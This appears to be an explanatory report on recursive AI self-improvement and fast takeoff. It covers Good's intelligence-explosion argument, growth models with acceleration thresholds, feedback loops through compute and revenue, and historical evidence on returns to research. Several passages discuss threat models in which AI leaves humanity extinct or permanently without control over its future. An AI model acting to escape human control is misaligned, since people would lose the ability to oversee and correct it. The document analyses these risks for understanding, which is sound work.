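# Whether AI that improves itself could bring a fast takeoff and disrupt a whole civilisation

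## What is a fast takeoff, and what has to be true for it to threaten a civilisation?

A fast takeoff is a rise in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. The usual proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research better. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, found a forerunner of the idea in a 1932 short story, and the statistician I. J. Good gave it its standard form in 1965. For decades afterwards, people discussed it mainly on internet forums and in popular books, often under the name "singularity", and few academics joined in. AI companies now treat it as a practical matter. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it hands a growing share of its development work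 to its own AI systems.

A fast takeoff and serious harm to a civilisation from AI could each happen without the other. Knowing what AI research consists of helps explain how they are connected.

### How an AI model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. To set those numbers, a computer feeds the network some text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a method that has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the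 kind of text that led to right answers.

All this requires compute, the computing power that a company uses to train models, run them and test ideas on them. A company can get a better model by using more compute, or by finding better algorithms, meaning a better network design or training procedure, that achieve more with the same compute. Researchers call the second kind of gain algorithmic efficiency, and they measure it by how much less training compute is needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training compute needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 did in 2019 has fallen by a factor of 700 since that year. This is an improvement of about two and a half times a year from better methods alone.

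Researchers find those methods mostly by experiment. They change something, train a model (usually a small one) and check whether it learned better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on these experiments, and only 10 per cent on the final training of models for release. The people involved do what Anthropic calls engineering, which is writing the code and keeping the training runs going, and research, which is deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. An AI system that took over both jobs would still need chips to run the experiments on.

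### Good's argument

Good had worked alongside Alan Turing, and his argument takes only a few lines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
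4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a condition to the last step, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave this condition out, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge restored it in *Technological Singularity*. Good nevertheless opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the year 2000. He was wrong about the date, though he did expect the machine to consist of "vast artificial neural circuitry".

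The argument is weakest at the word "unquestionably". The first three steps lead to one machine that designs better than people do, but they don't establish that its successor will improve on it by as much again, or as quickly. A designer twice as good makes no faster progress if the next improvement is twice as hard to find.

Chalmers rebuilt the argument premise by premise and named its missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He listed several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation led to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5, and kept halving, the compounded gain would never exceed about 21 per cent, which is too small to be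 an explosion.

Chalmers also replied to doubters that the thesis need only hold for one type of system, over enough generations to get from slightly better than human to vastly better. It doesn't have to hold for every possible system or continue to infinity. That makes Good's conclusion much easier to defend, but it doesn't settle how fast the explosion would be. To conclude that it would come "soon", Chalmers needed a separate premise that such machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain. The argument therefore shows that an explosion is conceivable and what it would require. Whether AI research meets those requirements has to be measured, and Good had nothing to measure when he made the argument.

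### Four things that go by one name

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, and evidence for a modest claim often ends up supporting a far bolder one.

The modest claim is that AI contributes to AI research. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term in this sense, applying it to AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", a phrase from an Anthropic research agenda. This definition covers a programmer who lets a chatbot write a test script, and engineers who use computers to design the next computer chip. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition this loose could fit almost any technology in history.

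Full automation requires much more. A month later, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and added that "we are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do at no greater cost than human researchers from research that it actually does. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs for some time after machines could replace them.

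Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee it, because progress still slows if each discovery makes the next one harder to find by more than it improves the AI systems looking for it. Progress can also accelerate while people still do part of the work. Whether it does depends on how strongly each part of the self-improvement loop responds to the others. Steady doubling doesn't count as acceleration in this sense, because the percentage growth rate stays the same. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that intelligence doubling every two years would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

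Cunningham and colleagues, like some other economists, reserve Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", illustrated this with simple arithmetic in 1996. Suppose that human-level AIs design computer chips, and that each doubling of chip speed takes two years of their work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings.

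Chalmers accepted that physics rules out the end point, but thought the process might still run a long way before it hit a physical limit. Thorstad is more sceptical of such curves. He cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth and implied an infinite population by 2026. A model of this kind that reaches infinity probably stopped describing the world some time before.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. For a takeoff, the self that matters is a company's whole research operation, including its staff, chips and experiments, in which today's model does some of the work. The phrase suggests something smaller, a single program rewriting its own code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed systems of roughly that kind and found that most of them stop improving after a few rounds, especially when nothing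 outside the system checks the results. That is only weak evidence about whether a company's progress would stall too.

### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Terms for the speed of a takeoff vary even more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Most of what people now call a fast takeoff, including the definition at the start of this section, is moderate on his scale.

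Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure world output instead. Under his definition, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reproduces, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A takeoff is fast if the first one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it.

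Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by today's standards. World output has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19 per cent a year. Over those four years, annual output would rise by as much as it had in all of history, and a year in which output doubles again could follow soon after. Christiano expected AI strong enough to transform the economy to appear some years before AI strong enough to overwhelm it. On his view, a slow takeoff therefore brings more upheaval early on than a fast one does.

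Past economic growth offers little guidance on fast takeoffs. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled without having already doubled over a period up to four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one in the millennia when farming began. Anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore have no precedent since the Bronze Age, and estimates of output that far back are not much better than guesses.

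Economic output may also be the wrong measure. Regulation, contracts and habit limit how fast new technology spreads through an economy, and critics of Christiano's definition point out that AI could become dangerous while growth figures still look ordinary. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, avoided part of this problem by measuring the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His measure depends on what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

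### What counts as disruption

Civilisation-scale disruption means a change that destroys a civilisation, permanently removes its control over its future, or remakes its main institutions faster than they can adapt. The first is extinction. In the second, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but they no longer decide what happens to them and cannot regain that power. In the third, people formally remain in charge, but courts, labour markets, armies and elections change faster than anyone can repair them. This upheaval may be terrible, but a civilisation can still recover from it.

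Thorstad summarises Bostrom's fear as artificial agents with the power to make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will", which is close to the first two grades. AI could cause institutional upheaval with much less power. Anthropic describes a future in which people still set the direction of research, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more and a government could watch its whole population. The same abilities could also bring enormous benefits, and Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among them. A claim that AI would "transform civilisation" is therefore vague unless it specifies a grade.

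### The chain of claims

Good's loop leads to any of these outcomes only if several separate claims hold. One that is easy to miss is that the gains must spread beyond AI research. The loop needs only the abilities that help with that research, and those may be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms while its usefulness in the rest of the economy hardly accelerates. Chalmers had already noted that an ability that feeds on itself improves other abilities only as far as they are correlated with it. He thought such a correlation likelier for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

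The table lists the claims in order, with invented probabilities. Each figure in the middle column is the chance that a claim is true if all the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Chance, given the claims above | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten years, AI systems do most AI research | 90% | 90% |
| The loop then keeps speeding up by itself | 70% | 63% |
| It takes AI far beyond human level in a few years, before any shortage stops it | 70% | 44% |
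| The new abilities reach well beyond AI research | 80% | 35% |
| The result disrupts the civilisation | 70% | 25% |

Someone with these opinions thinks each step is likely but the conclusion is unlikely. The result depends heavily on the probabilities chosen. A probability of 90 per cent at each step would make the conclusion 59 per cent likely, while 50 per cent at each step would make it 3 per cent likely.

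A sceptic can use this kind of calculation to make almost any conclusion look improbable by cutting the argument into enough steps. Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer if they ignore links between the claims. Plentiful compute, for instance, would make several of the claims more likely at once. The 25 per cent figure also covers only disruption by this one route. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI abilities froze at their mid-2026 level, so institutional upheaval could come without a takeoff. For the graver outcomes, a one-in-four chance would still be a serious risk.

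A further claim is that other civilisations reached the same point and failed there. That would make AI a candidate for the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter becomes a civilisation visible across space. This claim is much harder to satisfy than the others because it has to hold for nearly every civilisation that gets that far. If it has a 20 per cent chance of being true given everything in the table, the whole chain has a 5 per cent chance. If it is false, the danger to humanity is much the same, since a civilisation can ruin itself even if no other has.

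## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it die out?

A self-improvement loop speeds up if better AI helps research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas hinders it. Economists modeled that difficulty long before AI systems did any research, and one addition to their model accounts for AI's help.

### Research without AI

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. It tracks a stock of ideas, A, and the number of researchers, L. In AI research, A stands for algorithmic efficiency: when A doubles, half the training compute is enough to reach the same ability. The model gives the amount that researchers add to A each year:

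> new progress per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

δ (delta) only sets the overall pace. λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work among researchers. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, doubling A would double the new progress per year, but if β is 0.5, A has to quadruple to have the same effect.

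AI research has already used up some easy, one-time gains. Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

Suppose that β is 0.5, the number of researchers stays the same, and A is growing by 40 per cent a year. By the time A has quadrupled, the researchers add twice as much to it each year as before, but A is four times as large, so its growth rate has halved to 20 per cent. For any β above zero, the growth rate keeps falling if the number of researchers stays fixed.

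Jones attributed steady growth in the real world to a continuing rise in the number of researchers. In his model, when research effort grows at a constant rate, A grows at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. If it is 2, research effort growing by 10 per cent a year keeps algorithmic efficiency growing by about 20 per cent a year.

### Adding AI to the research staff

Cunningham and colleagues add AI ability to this model. In their version, better algorithms produce more able AI from the same training compute, and more able AI finds algorithmic improvements faster. Existing progress therefore affects new progress both directly and through AI ability.

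The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Three of them matter here:

- *s* is the direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on new progress, which is 1−β in Jones's model;
- *u* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI ability;
- *v* is the effect of AI ability on new progress.

Effects along a path multiply. If A rises by 1 per cent, AI ability rises by *u* per cent, which raises new progress by *u* × *v* per cent. Adding the direct path gives the total elasticity of new progress to existing progress:

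> E = s + u × v

The condition for acceleration follows in one step. The growth rate of A is new progress divided by A. When A rises by 1 per cent, the top of that fraction rises by E per cent and the bottom by 1 per cent, so the growth rate changes by about E − 1 per cent. That leaves three cases, all with human staff and chips fixed:

- If E is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and the percentage growth rate dwindles towards zero. The loop dies out.
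- If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- If E is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

For example, if *s* is 0.4, *u* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.5, then E is 0.8 and the loop dies out. If AI became twice as helpful to research, *v* would rise to 1 and E to 1.2, and progress would accelerate. But *v* is the number people know least about, as Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. By their paper's rough calibration, the loop is below the threshold for now but getting stronger.

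### The simplest version

Many discussions use a shortcut that avoids *v*. Suppose AI can do every part of AI research as well as a person. The size of the research staff is then the number of AI researchers that a company's chips can run. If doubling A also doubles the number that the same chips can run, A multiplies L in Jones's formula, and the exponent on A rises from 1−β to 1−β+λ. This exponent exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns to research exceed 1.

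The shortcut is popular because it uses past data to predict the loop's future. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the reasoning: if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, the returns are high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same test. Published estimates of the ratio of these two growth rates fall on both sides of 1.

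The shortcut may be too generous. Tadepalli objects that it lets quantity replace quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The shortcut may also be too strict. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it describes an explosion of labour, in which AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent. AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so where that brought greater gains. Ord's objection seems at least as strong as Tadepalli's, but it is much harder to quantify.

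### What the threshold looks like from inside

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a closely related threshold by a different route, and his version resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. A disease spreads when each case causes more than one further case. In the same way, a loop amplifies itself when a small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger gain in the next round. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the condition E > 1 can be rearranged as

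> (u × v) ÷ (1 − s) > 1

The numerator is how much AI contributes back to research, and the denominator is the rate at which research gets harder. Burtsev reduces the numerator to account for AI-written improvements that never reach the next model, such as those that fail their tests or that nobody has time to review.

The fraction doesn't include total research effort, so in Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its staff and chips makes faster progress without bringing the loop any closer to the threshold. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI improvement has become self-amplifying, since heavy spending could also produce it. Ordinary-looking progress is equally poor evidence against self-amplification, because a loop just above the threshold amplifies very slowly at first.

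### A worked example

Suppose that E is 1.2 and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A, takes one year. Once A has doubled, its growth rate is higher by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 per cent. Each doubling therefore takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before: 1 year, then 0.87, then 0.76, and so on. These times form a geometric series that adds up to about 7.7 years, when A becomes infinite on paper.

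If E is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. The table shows how many years each case takes to reach a given level of efficiency.

| Rise in algorithmic efficiency | E = 0.8 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 times | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| About 1,000 times | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| About 1,000,000 times | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Without limit | Never | Never | 7.7 |

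The three cases eventually diverge widely, but they are hard to tell apart early on. The first two doublings take 2.1 years when E is 0.8 and 1.9 years when E is 1.2, a difference that measurement uncertainty could easily hide. Growth also changes gradually around the threshold. When E is 1.05, a thousandfold rise takes 8.6 years instead of 10, and the point of infinite growth is 29 years away.

In Yudkowsky's example of chip-designing AIs, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which corresponds to an E of exactly 2. Ord traces the example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Its loop is much stronger than the one in the table, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of each new generation of chips.

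The calculation also depends on measuring A on a sensible scale. Ord warns of this with the example of chess programs, whose ratings have climbed roughly in a straight line. Every fixed gain in rating points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent, so the same progress is linear in ratings but exponential in odds. Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, the compute saved, but AI ability has none, so anyone who reports that it is accelerating needs to say on what scale.

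### Why infinity never arrives

The equations must fail before they reach infinity, partly because they treat feedback as instant. In practice, feedback comes in rounds. A company trains a model, tests it and puts it to work before it helps with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

He proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If a generation can never take less than a month, for example, only a limited number fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite.

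In the worked example with E at 1.2, the eleventh doubling begins after 5.8 years and takes only three months. If developing a new model also takes three months, then from about that point on, the gains from one doubling arrive too late to speed up the next, and the calculated date of 7.7 years no longer applies.

Growth can be fast even if each generation takes some minimum time. Suppose a system's ability, measured on some scale, starts at 2 and squares every six months. It reaches 65,536 after two years and a 309-digit number after five, though it never becomes infinite. No real system would behave like this, but the example shows that ruling out a mathematical singularity does little to rule out a fast takeoff.

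Burtsev's model gives a tighter limit for a loop not far above the threshold. If the loop's reproduction number is 1.5 and a round takes six months, an extra gain in research ability can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per round, or 2.25 per year. More chips and staff bring the loop closer to that limit but cannot push it past. To raise the limit, a company has to shorten the round or strengthen the feedback.

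### Why a spurt can end

E almost certainly isn't constant, though the discussion so far has treated it that way. It may well have been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could help with research at all. A loop could therefore begin below the threshold and cross it later as models become more useful.

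It could also fall back again. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt and describe two ways for one to end.

A self-improvement loop can stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that each use one unit of compute, and AI can find improvements in only one of them. If AI makes that step ten times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, and overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Making the same step a thousand times as efficient brings the total to 1.001, which is still slightly less than a twofold gain overall. Progress would be rapid at first, then stall until AI learned to improve the other step as well.

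A loop can also die out because there is little room for improvement. If software uses a chip at 50 per cent of its full speed, no improvement to the software can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

The two problems may well occur together. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as with making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with a new network design. Speeding up routines is ideal work for AI because a computer can time a routine in seconds, but there is a hard limit on how much faster a routine can get.

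Burtsev's model gives a more general reason for a loop to die out. He assumes that any given approach to AI has some maximum ability, and that research gets harder without limit as AI approaches it. If the strength of feedback stays the same, the reproduction number in his model is proportional to the distance left to the maximum. A loop whose reproduction number starts at twice the threshold therefore falls below the threshold once AI has covered more than half that distance. A new approach with a higher maximum could start another spurt. The maximum is an assumption, and nobody knows where it lies for current AI, so the model can explain why a spurt would end but not when.

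Chalmers argued that even a temporary acceleration may last long enough to matter. Cunningham and Whitfill examined the main reasons an acceleration might die out, including shortages of data and compute, and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### When AI pays for its own chips

The loop described so far runs on a fixed stock of chips. But AI companies sell their models' services and use the money to buy more chips, so the growth in chips becomes part of the loop rather than an outside input.

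Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled an economy in which many industries do research and discoveries in one make research in others more productive. In their model, AI strengthens both this technological feedback and an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. If the two together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

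*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, argues that growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This doesn't happen in an ordinary economy, because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers is fixed. AI weakens that limit by letting machines take over some of the workers' tasks.

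Cunningham and colleagues applied this framework to their own model and found that acceleration requires three quantities to add up to more than 1:

1. the strength of the research loop, (*u* × *v*) ÷ (1 − *s*), as before;
2. the strength of a loop in which more able AI earns money, the money buys training compute and data, and these make AI more able;
3. the strength of a loop in which the money buys compute to run experiments and AI researchers, which speeds up algorithmic progress.

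Take the numbers that gave an E of 0.8 earlier, a loop that dies out. The research loop then has a strength of 0.67. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in AI ability raises income by 0.3 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in training compute raises ability by 0.8 per cent, as algorithmic efficiency does. Leaving data aside, the training loop adds 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. If a 1 per cent rise in the compute for experiments and AI researchers speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.3 per cent, the remaining loop adds 0.12. The total is 1.03. No single loop could sustain an acceleration, but together they do. (All these figures are invented.)

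A simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, supports the same point more dramatically. When they automated all software research but only 5 per cent of research in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks didn't overturn this result, provided that AI took over further tasks fast enough.

The combination matters more here than the date because it suggests that modest automation elsewhere in the economy could tip a strong software loop into explosive growth. In a real economy, turning money into chips takes time, since someone has to build the factories, data centres and power supplies. For reasons like this, Cunningham and colleagues expect the economy-wide loops to be slower than the research loop.

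The economic loop is already running within individual companies, since better models bring in revenue that buys more compute. But outside investors still fund most of AI companies' spending, so for now the loop depends heavily on how much those investors expect AI to earn. Their expectations can fall much faster than a company's supply of chips.

Companies can also form a loop with each other, because they hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and use the same software. Suppose a small gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Alone, each company is below Burtsev's threshold. If both make the same gain at the same time, each then gets a further gain 1.1 times as large, 0.7 from its own and 0.4 from its rival's, so the pair is above the threshold. Measurements from inside one company could miss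 this acceleration.

### Why full automation is the wrong milestone

The model also shows why full automation of AI research is neither enough for acceleration nor necessary for it.

In the simplest version of the model, if AI does all the research, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, then the exponent on A is 1 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because the exponent is below 1, the loop dies out even with full automation.

Automation would nevertheless bring a large one-off jump. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Suppose the effective research staff grows a hundredfold overnight. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes about 16 times as fast, and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency that used to take a year takes 23 days. The next two doublings take 26 and 30 days as the loop slows. Even so, the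 first ten take only about 15 months and multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

The accelerating loop in the table, which had no such jump at the start, took 5.8 years to make the same gain. So a large enough initial jump could produce a fast takeoff without self-sustaining acceleration. But the calculation assumes that a hundred times as many researchers would be useful without any additional chips for their experiments, which is doubtful.

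Acceleration can also happen without full automation. Tadepalli treats research as many tasks, of which AI can do a growing share but never all, so the tasks left to people limit total output. If research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI can do 90 per cent of the work, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, and output can rise at most tenfold, however cheap the AI becomes. At 99 per cent, the limit is a hundredfold. The limits are much higher if extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. With the flexibility Tadepalli assumes in his main calculation, the limit at 90 per cent is about 370-fold.

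How quickly AI takes over the remaining human work matters more than whether it ever takes over all of it. The work people still do limits how fast progress can go, and that limit rises each time AI takes over more of the work. If it rises fast enough, people never hold progress back for long, even though they always have something left to do.

However, AI taking over more tasks is not enough by itself to speed up the loop. A company might have 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task but still needs as much computing power for each one, the company has the equivalent of 1,100 researchers at most. They cover more kinds of work, but their number is fixed, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

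Tadepalli therefore concludes that research speeds up only if two conditions hold. Each doubling of the total research done so far has to more than double the amount of work AI can do on the same chips, or the company will run short of AI systems to do research. It also has to more than double the limit set by the tasks that only people can do, or people will become the bottleneck. He finds the shortage of AI systems more likely, so a company that publishes only the share of its research done by AI leaves out the more important number, which is how fast the amount of work AI can do on the same chips is growing.

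## What does the record of past research and growth say about the loop?

Humanity has already been through one self-improvement loop. People found ideas that made it possible to feed more people, who then found more ideas. The loop sped up for most of history and stopped in the twentieth century.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models this loop with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can then use them, because inventing a plough takes the same work whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. The second, which follows Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, population grows until income per person falls back to its old level.

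Ashraf and Galor found support for the Malthusian assumption in data on the years 1 to 1500. Better technology and more productive land made populations denser in that period, but had no clear effect on living standards.

Together, the two assumptions make a strong loop. Kremer put land's share of output at no more than about a third. On that figure, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports at least 3 per cent more people at the same income. Even if ideas get harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, 3 per cent more inventors still produce 3 per cent more progress. The elasticity E, which has to exceed 1 for a loop to accelerate, is then 3.

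In such a loop, a larger population should grow faster in percentage terms. Kremer's figures for world population show this pattern until recently:

| Year | World population | Growth per year over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

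Population took more than 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 1, less than 250 years from 1600, and less than 40 from 1950. The 1960 model that implied an infinite population by 2026 described this acceleration.

Kremer's population series is good evidence that growth accelerated over the long run, but it doesn't give strong support to any exact formula. The early figures are very rough. There are only four estimates before 5000 BC, and the first growth rate is an average over 700,000 years, so many booms and collapses could be missing from it. Scholars' estimates of the distant past often resemble each other, but Equitable Growth, an economic research organisation, cautions that this agreement doesn't make them correct. Even the later data only loosely fit the pattern of larger populations growing faster. Population grew by 0.14 per cent a year after 1000 BC, when there were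 50 million people, but at less than half that rate after the year 1, when there were more than three times as many.

Kremer's second test relies less on the distant past. Among societies that could not have shared technology, those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. Comparing separate societies is useful because world history provides only a single case.

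The loop stopped because its Malthusian half, in which extra output leads to more people, stopped working. Kremer argues that population can grow only so fast, so incomes rose once technology improved faster than that, and people have fewer children at high incomes. Tom Davidson similarly says in an interview, *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, that extra output no longer turns into extra people. According to his interviewer's summary, Davidson thinks AI could restart the loop, with more output paying for more AI instead of more children.

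Any technological civilisation whose members share ideas, and whose population depends on how much it can produce, should have some version of this loop. Its history would then probably include a very long period of slow progress followed by a much shorter period of rapid progress. But Earth is the only example we have, and the loop ended here because people chose to have fewer children, which another species might never do. The human record also shows that a loop can run far above the threshold for millennia and then stop while technology is still improving.

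### How much harder do ideas get to find?

Once population growth slowed, economies could still expand research by devoting more of their resources to it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured what the extra effort achieved. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found rising effort and falling productivity per researcher everywhere they looked.

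They also examined the productivity of the whole US economy, meaning how much it produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year and research effort by about 5.2 per cent, so productivity rose about two and a half times while effort rose nearly thirtyfold. They estimated the returns to research at about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1. If the number of AI researchers grew only as fast as productivity, each doubling of productivity would take more than four times as long as the one before.

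However, ideas can get harder to find in a field whose returns are still well above 1, as happened with chips. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over roughly four decades, or about 7 per cent a year, while chip density doubled every two years, or about 41 per cent a year. This rough calculation puts the returns to chip research at around 5. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give similar figures in their 2025 report for Forethought: about 7 for computing hardware historically, and about 5 for graphics chips, the type used in AI, between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both may be somewhat too high.

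All these numbers depend on counting the right research. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they couldn't build a research series that covered everything relevant, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, refitted the US data and got returns of about 0.25, close to the original estimate, but found only weak evidence that measured research effort had affected productivity at all. A model in which effort made no difference fitted almost as well. Effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 yearly figures contain about as much information as three independent ones for separating the effect of effort from the growing difficulty of research. Most people will reasonably believe that research drives productivity anyway, but mainly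 for reasons other than these data.

### Returns to research in software

Returns for a whole economy may say little about AI algorithms. Erdil and colleagues therefore also estimated them for five kinds of software:

| Software | Period | Estimated returns | Approximate 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best option under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
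| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish is open source, and its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, so Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day. They converted the program's rating into computing power saved, treating about 99 rating points as a doubling. This gave them 255 measurements of progress, and effort had a statistically detectable effect, unlike in the US data.

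Chess also shows that the popular shortcut for estimating returns, dividing one growth rate by the other, can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which gives returns of 2.4. That is about three times the careful estimate, and it is above the threshold while the careful estimate is below it. The shortcut is valid only if both efficiency and testing have settled into steady growth, but Stockfish's progress included a large jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

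For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement, and they counted as researchers the people who had published papers on the subject. With so little data, the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The rate for SAT solvers, for instance, comes from combining Moore's law with a published remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, so the figure of 3.5 deserves little weight.

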